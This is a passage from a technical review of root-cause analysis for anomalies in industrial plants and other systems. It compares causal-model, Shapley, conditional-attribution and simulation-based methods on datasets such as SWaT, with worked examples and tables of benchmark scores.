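Three rivers in the north of England, the Hodder, the Ribble and the Calder, meet just upstream of a measuring station. Janzing and colleagues used daily flows from 2010 to 2018 to fit an equation for the flow at the station, with the flows in the three rivers as its direct causes. On 16 March 2019, the flow at the station was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean. Given the flows in the three rivers, the deviation was only 2.39, so nearly all of the extreme reading came from upstream.

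Three days earlier, all four stations had very high conditional scores. The likely explanation is heavy rain that morning, which was not in the graph. The noise terms correctly showed that the values at all four stations were unexpected, but they couldn't show the common source.

Rain also makes the equation hard to fit because it raises all the rivers together, so a regression can attribute water to one river when it came from another or fell directly around the station. For the 2022 version, Janzing and colleagues therefore assumed that all the water measured upstream reaches the station, instead of estimating the weights. They took the noise to be the flow at the station minus the sum of the other three flows. This model attributed each of four extreme days in March 2019 almost entirely to the upstream flows, which agrees with the raw measurements. The equivalent for a plant would be to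 write the balance of inflow and outflow for each tank and use the data only to estimate what the physics doesn't determine.

Yokoyama and colleagues examined the five largest errors of a model that forecasts inflow to the Taisetsu Dam in Japan. Their method ranked two measures of soil water upstream of the dam highest, but a simple ranking by distance from the mean did too. Because the true causes of the errors are also unknown, the case adds little to the evidence from the simulations.

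### Broken links and curved equations

In these models, every fault belongs to a variable, but a real fault can lie in the connection between two variables. If a pipe between a pump and a tank leaks, for example, the pump runs normally and the tank is undamaged. In an ordinary structural causal model, the leak would appear as unusual noise at the tank, which narrows the search but doesn't identify the pipe if the tank has several inlets.

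In *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) give each link in the graph its own noise term. The weight with which one variable affects another can then vary a little in normal operation, and a leak appears as an unusually low weight. A single reading can't separate noise in the variables from noise in the links, since it provides one equation for several unknowns. They therefore take a batch of abnormal readings and re-estimate the weights, starting from their normal values. This can identify a leak because the missing water is proportional to the pump's flow. They then run Integrated Gradients from normal noise values to the observed ones, which assigns every variable and every link a share of the anomaly.

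On 1,000 random graphs with faults in both variables and links, the method had an average NDCG of 0.918, compared with 0.818 for the Shapley version. In a simulated online shop, where the readings are delays in 11 connected services, the method scored about the same as the Shapley version on faulty services (0.910 and 0.904) but much higher on faulty links (0.924 and 0.778). The comparison on links isn't quite fair because the Shapley version has no noise terms for them. The researchers instead improvised a score for each link by multiplying the scores of the variables at its ends.

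The gain in speed is more convincing. Integrated Gradients took under a minute for a target with around 200 upstream variables. The exact Shapley calculation took more than two hours once there were over 20 upstream variables, and a version that samples orderings of the variables took about an hour for 200. A plant with SWaT's 51 variables would need one of the faster methods.

The equations in most of these tests are linear, and many of those in a plant are not. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, fit the equations with neural networks and allow the size of the noise to depend on the state of the system. They also replace the straight line of Integrated Gradients. A second set of networks learns the slope of the log-probability of the noise, which indicates the direction of more normal values. From the anomaly,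 the method takes many small, partly random steps in that direction and adds up each noise term's contribution on the way. The table gives NDCG, multiplied by 100, for three simulated systems:

| Method | Random graphs, nonlinear | Online shop, linear | Supply chain, top position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients over noise terms, learned path | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Gradients over noise terms, straight line | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
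| Shapley values over noise terms | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Size of each noise term | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Distance from the mean | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

Every method that uses the causal graph beat distance from the mean, which suggests that using noise instead of readings matters most. The new method had an advantage on the nonlinear graphs and in the supply chain, but not in the linear shop. It is less clear whether dividing up a target's score helps. Ranking the variables by the size of their own noise, as in step 3 of the 2019 method, did better than Shapley values on the random graphs but much worse in the shop. The supply-chain results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of over 40 points for two methods.

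*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* points out that these methods locate the origin of an anomaly without explaining how it arose. An unusual noise term at a tank's level sensor could come from a leak or from an attacker who replaced the reading, and the two affect downstream variables differently.

### Simpler rules when the equations are unknown

Tracing an anomaly means evaluating the fitted equations at values that normal recordings rarely or never contain, where the equations are least reliable. Orchard and colleagues propose two rules that need no equations. Both start from each variable's own outlier score, which can be estimated by counting how many normal readings were at least as extreme.

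Their first rule, Smooth Traversal, requires the causal graph. It subtracts the highest score among a variable's direct causes from the variable's own score, and selects the variable with the largest increase. In the two-sensor example, the scores are 3.09 for X and 3.38 for Y. If X causes Y, X's increase is 3.09, since it has no causes, and Y's is 0.29, so the rule selects X. If Y causes X, Y's increase is 3.38 and X's is zero, so the rule selects Y. Unlike an older rule, which picks an anomalous variable whose direct causes are all normal, Smooth Traversal doesn't require a threshold for what counts as anomalous.

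The rule relies on the principle that weak anomalies rarely cause strong ones, which *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* establishes in a more general form. If a variable is far more abnormal than its causes, its own mechanism is the likely culprit. Orchard and colleagues prove that, with one root cause among $n$ variables in a polytree, the chance that a healthy variable shows an increase of $\delta$ or more is at most

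$$1 - (1 - e^{-\delta})^{n-1}$$

For two variables and an increase of 3.09, this chance is 4.6 percent. For 51 variables it is 90 percent, so the same increase would be almost no evidence. With 51 variables, the increase must be about 6.9 to lower the chance to 5 percent, which is roughly the difference in score between an ordinary reading and one that occurs once in a thousand. A week of normal data at one reading per second allows scores up to 13.3, so an increase of that size can be measured. But every value outside the recorded range gets the same maximum score, so several variables may tie after a violent disturbance.

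Score Ordering, the second rule, also doesn't need the graph. It lists the variables from the highest score down and stops when the next score is so far below the top one that the root cause is unlikely to be further down. In the two-sensor example, the difference of 0.29 is much too small to stop after the first variable, so the rule returns both X and Y. Without causal knowledge, neither can be ruled out. In a plant with 51 variables and at most three direct causes for each, the list must continue until the next score is about 8 below the top one to give 95 percent confidence, so it could be long.

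Orchard and colleagues tested the rules on random graphs that were not limited to polytrees, with faults of two to three standard deviations. Smooth Traversal was among the three best methods, along with the older traversal rule and the full Shapley method, which uses much more information. Score Ordering did worse, and its success rate fell as the number of variables grew from 20 to 100. The ranking was different on measurements from two cloud-software systems and on simulated business data, where methods that fit equations sometimes beat both rules.

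Control loops are a harder case. In the earlier example of a pump that runs too fast for the water demand, the pump's outlier score is only about 1 when demand is at its mean, because its flow is within the usual range. The change in the tank level has a score of about 27. The largest increase is therefore at the tank, so Smooth Traversal identifies it as the root cause. The noise terms correctly identify the pump, because its flow differs from the flow expected at that demand by ten times the typical error, while the tank level is changing as expected from the pump's flow and the demand. The graph is not a polytree, since demand affects the level both directly and through the pump, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. Orchard and colleagues argue that such cases are rare among linear systems in general, but control loops create them by design.

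The same principle can test a proposed graph. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) reject a graph if it can't explain how a known anomaly spread, for example because it would require weak anomalies to have caused strong ones.

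## What the causal graph must contain and where it comes from

Someone must decide what the variables in a structural causal model of a plant represent before the model can be used to trace a fault. A level gauge and the water level it measures can go wrong separately, but the noise-based methods use a single variable for both. The model also needs causal arrows between its variables, which are hard to infer from recorded data when the plant has a control loop.

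### Wrong readings and changed processes

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, by Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, represents each quantity with two variables, a true state $X_j^*$ and a recorded value $X_j$. Quantities affect one another only through their true states, and in normal operation each recorded value equals its true state. A measurement anomaly replaces $X_j$ with an unrelated value and leaves downstream variables unchanged, while a mechanistic anomaly replaces $X_j^*$ and so changes them too.

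Suppose the two-sensor example has a third sensor, Z, which equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. X reads 0 and Y reads 5. If Z reads 0, a single false reading at Y explains all three readings. A true Y of 5 would require a second failure to keep Z so low. If Z reads 5, a single change in Y's mechanism explains all three.

Suhr and colleagues compare such explanations by their probability. For a false reading, the calculation averages over the true values of Y that X makes likely. If both kinds of anomaly are equally common and produce the same range of values, a false reading is about 190,000 times as probable as a changed mechanism when Z reads 0, but a changed mechanism is about 730 times as probable as a false reading when Z reads 5.

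Without Z, the two explanations are equally probable. Suhr and colleagues show that, under the same conditions, nobody can tell them apart at a variable that affects no other variable, however much data there is. Y in the original example is such a variable, and so would be an analyser at the end of a water plant if no controller used its reading.

Their algorithm, CALI (Causal Anomaly Localization and Inspection), needs a causal graph but no separate recording of normal operation:

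1. Fit an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes. The fit uses medians, so a few anomalies in the data do little harm.
2. Estimate how large each equation's errors normally are.
3. Treat every value as normal at first, then try out a false reading or a changed mechanism at one variable at a time, starting with the most promising.
4. Keep a proposed fault only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for adding a fault.

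Checking every combination is impossible in a plant. Each variable can have no fault, either kind of fault, or both, so 51 variables have about 5 × 10³⁰ combinations. In a test with only three variables, CALI's results were close to those of the full search, and CALI took 48 seconds while the full search took 1,191.

On simulated data with 15 variables, CALI located root causes better than its competitors, and a version that had to learn the graph came a close second. The researchers also used Causal Chambers, a physical apparatus built to test causal methods. With the true graph and medium-sized disturbances, CALI found around 90 percent of the root causes.

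SHAP did surprisingly well in the same test. Applied to an autoencoder, without any graph, it matched CALI on strong disturbances and beat the version of CALI with a learned graph. However, the researchers used the true proportion of anomalies to clean its training data, which helped it. They also point out that no causal chain in the apparatus has more than two arrows, which limits how far blame can spread. A disturbance in SWaT can pass through many more components.

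On a dataset of proteins in human immune cells, where the disturbances were weak, every method did badly. SHAP found 28 percent of the root causes, CALI with a learned graph found 24 percent, and CALI with the accepted graph found 19 percent, each with a reported spread of four to five points. The accepted graph may have lowered accuracy because the cells contain feedback loops, and the researchers had deleted an arrow to remove one of these loops from the graph. When CALI found the right variable, it identified the kind of anomaly correctly in 86 to 90 percent of cases.

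Very large faults cause a different problem, because the fitted curves are unreliable far outside the range of the data. In simulations, limiting every value to about six standard deviations from its median largely solved this. A plant may need the same precaution, since some manipulations in WADI reached 91 standard deviations.

A changed mechanism can also be harmless. On New York taxi records, CALI correctly flagged a trip of 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes as a false reading. It also classified two rides that cost exactly $52 as mechanistic anomalies, but $52 was the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport. The flat fare was an ordinary rule missing from the model, like the holiday in the Indian office building.

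### When a controller acts on a false reading

Suhr and colleagues acknowledge that their model fails if a recorded value feeds into a later mechanism. This happens constantly in a controlled plant. In the LIT-301 attack, for example, the false reading of 1100 mm started a real pump.

CALI would probably misdiagnose this attack. In its graph, the arrow to the pump starts at the true level, so CALI would need a second fault at the pump to explain why the pump started after a false reading. A true rise to 1100 mm explains both the reading and the pump starting with one fault. The operator would see a diagnosis of an overfull tank while the tank was draining.

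The graph therefore needs an arrow from the reading to the command. It also has to be unrolled in time, so that the loop becomes a chain:

```
true level (t) ───────────────► true level (t+1)
     │                                ▲
     ▼                                │
reading (t) ──► command (t) ──► pump (t)
```

The attack removes only the arrow from the true level to the reading. Everything else still follows from the plant's ordinary rules, so one fault is now enough to explain the whole event.

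The true level isn't in the recording, so the model has to infer it from the flows in and out. Suppose the level is steady at 800 mm until the attack begins, and the pump then lowers it by 1 mm per second. In the first second, the reading jumps by 300 mm without any water to account for it. After that, the reading stays at 1100 mm although the flows imply a drop of 1 mm per second. If random errors of 1 mm per second are normal, each of these later discrepancies looks ordinary, and a method that examines one time step at a time misses the attack after the jump. To detect it, the model has to keep a running total of the discrepancies. Over seven minutes they add up to 420 mm, while independent random errors would typically add up to about 20 mm.

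In *From Graphs to Gradients*, Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who fixes the level reading of a feed tank at a low value. The controller keeps the inflow pump on and the outlet valve closed until the tank overflows. Both commands are correct for the reading, so a graph that contains only the control rules shows nothing wrong. The fault shows up only in the water balance, because water keeps flowing in but the recorded level doesn't rise.

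Where the attacker inserts the false value also matters. If the false value reaches only the detector's copy of the data, the controller still acts on the true reading and CALI's original assumption holds. A graph that covers both kinds of attack needs one variable for the value the controller receives and another for the value in the log.

### Three sources of arrows

Engineers can take the arrows from the plant's documents or estimate them from recordings. Granger causality, a common way to estimate them, tests whether the past of X improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. The PC algorithm is the best-known method in a broader family called causal discovery. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link if the pair is independent, either outright or once the values of some other variables are known. It then works out the direction of as many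 remaining links as it can from the pattern they form.

| Source | What goes in | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings and physical equations | Pipe diagrams, control programs, balances of mass and energy | The plant matches its documents, and the fault opens no new path |
| Granger causality | Normal recordings in time order | The data include all common causes and are frequent enough to show delays |
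| Causal discovery (PC algorithm) | Normal recordings, often with some known rules | The data include all common causes, and independent variables have no arrow between them |

Malarkkan and colleagues criticise Granger causality because it is limited to linear relations and pairs of variables, and because it doesn't support interventions. Extended versions deal with the first two problems. The third is more basic, because an operator may not be able to change an outcome by changing a variable that predicts it well.

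**Hidden common causes** can add false links to a graph learned from data. Suppose an unrecorded change in a plant's operating mode alters the flow after one second and the pressure after three. Past flow then predicts pressure, so a Granger test adds an arrow from flow to pressure. The PC algorithm also keeps a link between them, because no recorded variable explains the correlation. A pipe diagram wouldn't contain the false arrow, but it would probably leave out influences such as the weather. The noise terms of several variables would then be correlated, as in the example where rain raised all the rivers.

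Hidden variables may do only limited damage. When Suhr and colleagues hid up to half of the variables in their simulations, CALI's performance fell only modestly. They didn't count faults in the hidden variables themselves, which no method could have located.

**Feedback.** A good controller can hide a real cause by cancelling its effect. In the earlier example of a pump that follows water demand, the tank level changes by the pump's flow minus the demand, plus a small error. Demand directly drains the tank, but the pump replaces the water, so the correlation between demand and the change in level is exactly zero. The PC algorithm therefore removes the arrow between them.

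It then makes a second mistake. Demand and the change in level are independent of each other, but each is correlated with the pump. The algorithm's standard rule treats this pattern as two separate causes of one effect, so it draws an arrow from the tank level to the pump, which is backwards. If a fault makes the pump run too fast by 1 while demand is at its mean, the deviations, in units of normal noise, are:

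| Graph used to fit the equations | Pump | Change in tank level |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 10 | 0 |
| Graph from the PC algorithm | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| The same, after an engineer reverses the wrong arrow | 10 | 7.0 |

With the learned graph, the healthy tank gets as much blame as the broken pump. Reversing the arrow ranks the pump first again, but the tank still looks faulty because the arrow from demand is missing. More data wouldn't reveal that arrow, since the true correlation is zero. The control program and the water balance would supply all three arrows.

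Unrolling the graph in time removes the feedback loop, but the pump can still cancel the effect of demand on the level. Granger causality has the same problem, because past demand predicts little about the level if the pump always compensates.

SWaT logs only one row a second, so if a valve changes the flow in a tenth of a second, both changes usually appear in the same row. Earlier rows for the valve may then add nothing to a forecast of the flow, so the Granger test can miss the arrow from the valve to the flow. The PC algorithm can still link the two, but it can't use the timestamps to tell which changed first. If the pair is a sensor reading and a command, the control program shows which comes first.

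The arrows in the causal graph can change with the operating mode. Closing a valve disconnects a pump from the tank it normally fills, so a graph learned from all modes together may be wrong in each of them. Drawings and control programs can describe each mode separately, provided the data show which mode is active.

Malarkkan and colleagues want to update the graph continuously as the plant changes. They also suggest raising an alarm when arrows appear, disappear or change strength, but acknowledge that temporary fluctuations are hard to distinguish from lasting changes. A slow attack could gradually become part of the updated graph and stop looking abnormal.

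### How wrong can a graph be?

Learning a graph was difficult even under laboratory conditions. When Suhr and colleagues ran a discovery algorithm on Causal Chambers, only 10 to 14 percent of the arrows it found were in the true graph, and it missed more than 80 percent of the true arrows. Removing all anomalies from the data beforehand made no consistent difference.

They also damaged the true graph on purpose and measured how many root causes CALI still found. For medium-sized disturbances, it found 87 percent with the intact graph, and the changes in percentage points were:

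| Number of wrong arrows | Arrows added | Arrows deleted | Arrows reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| 12 | +0.6 | −9.3 | −10.2 |
| 20 | +0.6 | −15.3 | −13.9 |

Extra arrows did no harm, which fits the earlier results of Yokoyama and colleagues. An engineer who is unsure about an arrow should therefore probably include it, as long as its direction is clear. This advice may not apply to systems with long causal chains or with controllers that cancel disturbances, because this apparatus has neither.

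### Causal digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a plant and mirrors its state. Homaei and colleagues build one around a structural causal model and combine causal discovery with engineering rules:

1. Add copies of every variable, shifted back by one to five time steps.
2. For each variable, keep at most ten candidate causes whose past carries the most information about it.
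3. Run the PC algorithm on each of these small groups.
4. Set directions with known rules, such as earlier before later, flow sensors before level sensors, and controller outputs before actuators.

For SWaT, this took 23 minutes and produced a graph with 127 arrows. At one row per second, five time steps cover only five seconds, but tank levels in SWaT take minutes to respond. The graph can represent these slower effects only as chains of short steps. Homaei and colleagues found that longer windows of ten or twenty steps led to overfitting.

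Nobody has a complete reference graph for SWaT, so this graph was checked indirectly. Of the arrows that could be verified, 90.8 percent agreed with physical rules such as "tank levels determine pump activation". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar rules had already been used to help set the arrows' directions. The percentage also does not measure how many arrows are missing.

A second check used simulated systems with known graphs, and the algorithm recovered most of their structure. The simulated version of SWaT had 51 variables but only 45 arrows, about a third as many as the graph learned from the real plant, so it was presumably easier to recover. The most relevant check compared the model's predictions with 23 changes that plant operators had made, and the predictions were 92 to 96 percent accurate. This is weaker evidence if the operators were reacting to the plant's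 readings, because a model based on correlations might then have predicted the results too.

Homaei and colleagues report that their method ranked the correct root cause first in 78.4 percent of cases, compared with 48.7 percent for Integrated Gradients, 45.2 percent for SHAP and 41.8 percent for LIME. They give the same 78.4 percent both for three datasets combined and for SWaT alone. They write that the full code is available but later say that the data and code are not public, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

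Their formula can also rank an effect above its cause. For each variable, they calculate how much forcing it from its normal value to its abnormal one would change the total anomaly score. In the two-sensor example with X causing Y, the result is 0.50 for X and 0.55 for Y. Y ranks higher for the same reason as with causal Shapley values. Their method first calculates the deviations of the two mechanisms, which are 2 for X and 1 for Y and give the right order.

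### An energy function instead of arrows

Evangelatos and colleagues avoid the problem of finding directions by using a graph without any. They call their method physics-inspired because it borrows from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with many interacting particles. An energy function assigns low values to normal states of the plant and high values to abnormal ones:

$$E(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \phi_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad p(x) \propto e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

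The first sum covers single components and the second covers linked pairs. The links are based on the plant's layout and control logic. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly probability falls as energy rises. A component's main score is the size of the energy's slope with respect to that component's value. Other scores measure curvature and "free energy", which averages over the possible states of all other components.

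If the variables are normally distributed and $\beta$ is 1, the energy is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the main score is half the slope in a saliency map. The two plants with identical data but opposite causal directions have the same energy function, and X and Y have equal scores in both. Evangelatos and colleagues accept that the energy function can't determine causal direction. In their overflow example, the direction has to come from knowledge of the control logic and the order of events.

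The energy has no useful slope with respect to an on/off component, so the method compares the energy with the component on and with it off. This avoids intermediate states, such as a partly open valve, that cause problems for saliency maps. But the score is the absolute difference between the two energies, so a pump gets the same score whether it is correctly on or wrongly off.

The researchers tested the method on SWaT against GNNExplainer, which explains a graph neural network's output by finding a small part of the graph that preserves it. They report that the method's first-ranked component became almost always correct as they included more of SWaT's variables, while GNNExplainer's accuracy stayed near zero. A broader measure of ranking quality fell for both methods as the number of variables grew. The comparison doesn't include raw-error ranking, SHAP or any causal method. The researchers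 describe the ground truth as the components "affected" during each attack. If these include downstream components, a high score doesn't show that the method separates causes from symptoms.

### Rerunning the failure in a simulator

If a plant has a good simulator, engineers don't need to learn a causal graph from data. They can remove a suspected cause, rerun the event and see whether the failure still occurs. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality makes this test precise for particular past events and also covers cases where the simple version fails. For example, if two open valves would each overfill a tank, the tank still overfills if only one is closed, but both are still causes under the theory.

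Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, apply the theory to a simulated self-driving car that hits an obstacle. They look for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the crash when all the others are removed. To keep the explanation relevant, they include only obstacles that the car's sensors observed and require that the car hit the same obstacle as before, since removing one obstacle can prevent the original crash and cause a different one.

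Testing every set of obstacles takes many runs, so Elimelech and colleagues first remove obstacles at random to estimate each one's "responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set containing it whose removal prevents the crash. They then test the most responsible obstacles first. On 32 crashes, explanations typically contained two or three obstacles. With 15 obstacles, the full search took a median of 1,152 runs, and the guided search took 399, including 200 for the estimates. With six obstacles, the guided search took more runs than the full search, 237 against 64.

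Removing an obstacle is a crude change that often leaves several obstacles with the same responsibility score. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, move obstacles instead and give more responsibility to those that need only a small shift to prevent the crash. In one example, five obstacles that had tied at 1 received new scores from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three that made up the explanation ranked highest. Across two driving simulators, the new ranking also reduced the number of runs needed.

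A plant is harder to analyse this way than a track because its components react to each other, while the obstacles on a track are independent. In the LIT-301 attack, restoring the true reading would have kept the tank from draining, but so would holding the pump off. The false reading and the running pump therefore both count as causes of the low level, although only the reading was tampered with. To find the root cause, the investigator has to remove possible outside changes in the simulation while letting the controller respond normally, and must also guess which component an attacker changed, when, and to what value.

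*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) replaces repeated simulation with a logical search. The method describes a system by its possible states and the steps between them, then uses an automated solver to look for runs that meet the definition of a cause. It still requires a model or logs of the system's behaviour. A simulator also contains the causal directions, because its programmers specified how each command changes the flows and how the flows change the levels.

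## Attribution and causal methods compared on the same attacks

Few plants have a simulator good enough to rerun a failure, so most operators would have to choose between a causal graph of doubtful quality and an attribution method that needs no graph. Researchers have scored both kinds of method on SWaT, and two attribution methods, ShaTS and conditional attribution, scored best in the main comparison. Both handle a sensor's readings over time differently from ordinary SHAP.

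### Whole sensors as players

Users of ordinary SHAP calculate Shapley values first and then add them up for each sensor. ShaTS (Shapley values for Time Series models) groups the readings first and treats each group as one player in the Shapley formula. A group can hold all the readings from one component, one time step or one stage of the plant, which gave 44, 10 or 6 players respectively in the SWaT test in *ShaTS*. The calculation fills in left-out groups from a sample of training windows, regardless of the values in the groups it keeps, so the results are marginal Shapley values.

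In theory, grouping inputs by sensor changes a sensor's share only when three or more inputs interact. If the output contains only single inputs and products of two inputs, adding up the exact individual shares gives each sensor the same total as grouping. In the product $x_1x_2y$, for example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two readings of sensor X and $y$ is a reading of sensor Y. If all three are 1 and the baseline is zero, the individual shares add up to 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y, while grouping gives each sensor 1/2.

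Much of ShaTS's practical gain over KernelSHAP probably comes from better sampling. The detector read 10 time steps of 69 inputs (on/off components take up more than one input each), or 690 numbers. KernelSHAP, at its library's automatic setting, drew 3,428 subsets, about five per number. ShaTS was allowed 880 subsets for each of its 44 components. KernelSHAP's estimates were therefore probably noisy, which spreads credit over many components.

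The contrast between ShaTS and ordinary SHAP is clearest in Attack 19, which targeted the conductivity analyser AIT-504. ShaTS gave AIT-504 91.7 percent of the total attribution. Ordinary SHAP would have shown an operator three nearly equal scores: 17.9 percent for another analyser, 17.8 percent for AIT-504 and 17.7 percent for a level sensor.

The detector caught 21 attacks. According to *ShaTS*, the new method ranked an attacked component first in 14 of them and ordinary SHAP did so in 6, but the paper's results table supports only 13 and 5. The new method ranked an attacked stage of the plant first in 19 attacks, and SHAP did so in 8.

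A large share of the attribution doesn't mean a component was probably attacked. In attacks 26 and 30, the attackers changed several components, including pump P-101, but ShaTS gave 88.0 and 91.6 percent to P-102, an unattacked pump in the same stage. In attack 34, where P-101 was the only target, ShaTS ranked it first, but with just 9.1 percent.

Like the detector by Yar and colleagues, this one learned from labelled attacks. The researchers cut the recording into pieces of 1,000 rows and used the last fifth of each piece for testing, so the model had usually seen other parts of the same attack in training. About 12 percent of the windows used to fill in left-out groups came from attacks. Both choices make the test easier or less realistic than one with alarms about something new.

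### Replacing a sensor's readings with normal ones from a similar situation

Conditional attribution, by Mishra and colleagues, drops the Shapley formula. It replaces one sensor's readings and records how far the anomaly score falls. Let $W$ be the window that set off the alarm, $W_j$ the readings of sensor $j$ in it, and $W_{-j}$ everything else. The attribution of sensor $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{W'_j \sim p(W_j \mid W_{-j})}\big[f(W) - f(W_{-j}, W'_j)\big]$$

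where $f$ is the detector and $p$ describes normal operation. The replacement readings $W'_j$ are thus what sensor $j$ would normally show, given what all the other sensors show. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly in a plant with 51 variables, so the method searches the normal recordings for similar situations:

1. Leave out sensor $j$ and compress the rest of the window to a few numbers.
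2. Find the three normal windows whose compressed versions are closest.
3. Copy sensor $j$'s readings from each of these windows into the alarm window, run the detector, and average the drop in score.
4. Repeat for every sensor and sort the results.

Compression helps because small, irrelevant fluctuations across a window's 50 time steps and 51 variables would dominate a direct comparison. One version of the method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of neural network, to compress each window to 8 numbers. The other compresses each window to 10 numbers using UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar windows close together.

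Mishra and colleagues justify the extra work with their bound on the gap between the conditional and marginal versions. Both versions average the same score over different replacements, so the averages differ by at most the score's steepest slope times the distance between the two distributions of replacements. But the slope of a sum of squared errors increases without limit as the errors grow, so the bound exists only if the readings stay within a fixed range.

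For the two-sensor detector, and any other that uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, the exact conditional attribution has a simple form:

$$\phi_j = \frac{(x_j - m_j)^2}{v_j} - 1$$

where $m_j$ and $v_j$ are the mean and variance of sensor $j$ given all the other readings. The fraction is Alcala and Qin's reconstruction-based contribution for this detector. Their guarantee for large false readings therefore carries over, including the possibility of ties.

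With X = 2 and Y = 3, the attributions are −0.5 for X and 0 for Y, whichever sensor causes the other. Y ranks first in both plants, so the method gets one of them wrong, as any method without causal information must. But with X = 20 and Y = 21, X gets 179.5 and Y gets 0, because X is far from its expected value given Y, while Y is close to its expected value given X. A large fault in one sensor can therefore stand out from the other readings without a causal model.

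In real recordings, late in an attack, the rest of the plant may be in a state that no normal recording contains, so even the three closest windows may be a poor match.

### The scores

The comparison uses recall at $k$, the share of an attack's manipulated variables ranked in the top $k$, averaged over all attacks. If the attackers manipulated two variables and one is in the top three, recall at 3 is 0.5 for that attack. On average, a random ranking scores $k$ divided by the number of variables, which is 0.059 for the top three of SWaT's 51.

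Mishra and colleagues also used MSDS (Multi-Source Distributed System), a dataset recorded from a cloud-computing testbed with injected faults. The dataset has only ten variables, so choosing the top three at random scores 0.30.

| Method | SWaT, top 3 | SWaT, top 5 | SWaT, top 10 | MSDS, top 3 | MSDS, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional attribution, VAE | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
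| Conditional attribution, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 | 0.915 | 0.986 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.311 | 0.467 |
| AERCA | 0.290 | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.908 | 0.974 |
| ε-Diagnosis | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.266 | 0.452 |
| CIRCA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.860 | 0.917 |
| RCD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.573 | 0.984 |
| Random order | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

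KernelSHAP did no better than chance on either dataset. This is hard to reconcile with other tests on SWaT, where SHAP ranked an attacked component first in 6 percent of attacks (Avdalović and colleagues), about a quarter (*ShaTS*) or 45 percent (Homaei and colleagues). Each window here has 2,550 inputs, so sampling noise is again a likely cause. ShaTS also computes marginal Shapley values and scored seven times as high, so KernelSHAP's result is weak evidence against Shapley values themselves.

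The lead of conditional attribution over ShaTS is more convincing, because it held for all five detectors that the researchers tried:

| Detector | KernelSHAP | ShaTS | Conditional, VAE | Conditional, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.055 | 0.393 | 0.537 | 0.481 |
| Autoencoder | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.041 | 0.407 | 0.490 | 0.462 |
| Convolutional network (TCN) | 0.046 | 0.462 | 0.555 | 0.569 |
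| Transformer | 0.092 | 0.475 | 0.564 | 0.518 |

The main table uses the variational autoencoder, where the gap is widest at 0.14. With the other detectors, the better version of conditional attribution led by 0.08 to 0.11.

The scores also depend on the window length and the number of similar windows used. With the VAE version, recall at 3 was 0.592 for windows of 5 time steps, 0.537 for 50 and 0.287 for 500. Using one similar window instead of three lowered recall from 0.537 to 0.472, and using ten raised it slightly to 0.550. The researchers report the middle settings as their main result, not the highest-scoring ones.

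The methods ran at similar speeds, each taking about 19 to 22 seconds to explain one SWaT window. That is too slow to explain every second of data, but Fung and colleagues recommend waiting 25 to 50 seconds after an alarm anyway.

### Where the causal scores come from

In the table, attribution outscores the causal methods AERCA, RCD and CIRCA on a real plant, but Mishra and colleagues seem to have copied the causal methods' scores instead of running the methods themselves. Those scores, and the ones for ε-Diagnosis, match to three decimals the scores in *Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series* (Han, Absar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced AERCA. Mishra and colleagues also varied their own method's settings on the SWaT attacks, but not the causal methods' settings.

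The two tests also differ. Han and colleagues used 20 SWaT sequences with one reading every ten seconds, while the results for conditional attribution cover 36 attacks. It's unclear how many root causes each sequence had. The AERCA paper gives an average of 13.35 root variables per SWaT sequence, but the table in *ShaTS* never lists more than three attacked components for one attack. If the scoring counted about 13 root causes per sequence, a random order would have scored about 0.26, and AERCA's 0.290 would be only slightly better than chance.

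AERCA learns Granger causality with neural networks. It predicts all the variables $x_t$ from their last $K$ values and treats the remainder as noise:

$$u_t = x_t - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k(x_{t-k})\,x_{t-k}$$

The matrices $\omega_k$ hold the strength of each variable's influence on every other variable. During training on normal data, one penalty pushes most of these influences towards zero and another pushes the noise terms towards independence. A second part of the network rebuilds the readings partly from the noise terms. After an alarm, AERCA divides each variable's noise by its usual size and ranks the variables by the result.

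AERCA's ranking is close to raw-error ranking because its noise term is a prediction error, and the prediction can draw on the past of every variable. The scores are also similar. AERCA's recall at 5 was 0.330. In tests by Fung and colleagues, raw errors from neural networks put 35 to 40 percent of all manipulated variables in the top five, counting undetected ones as failures, although those tests covered three plants.

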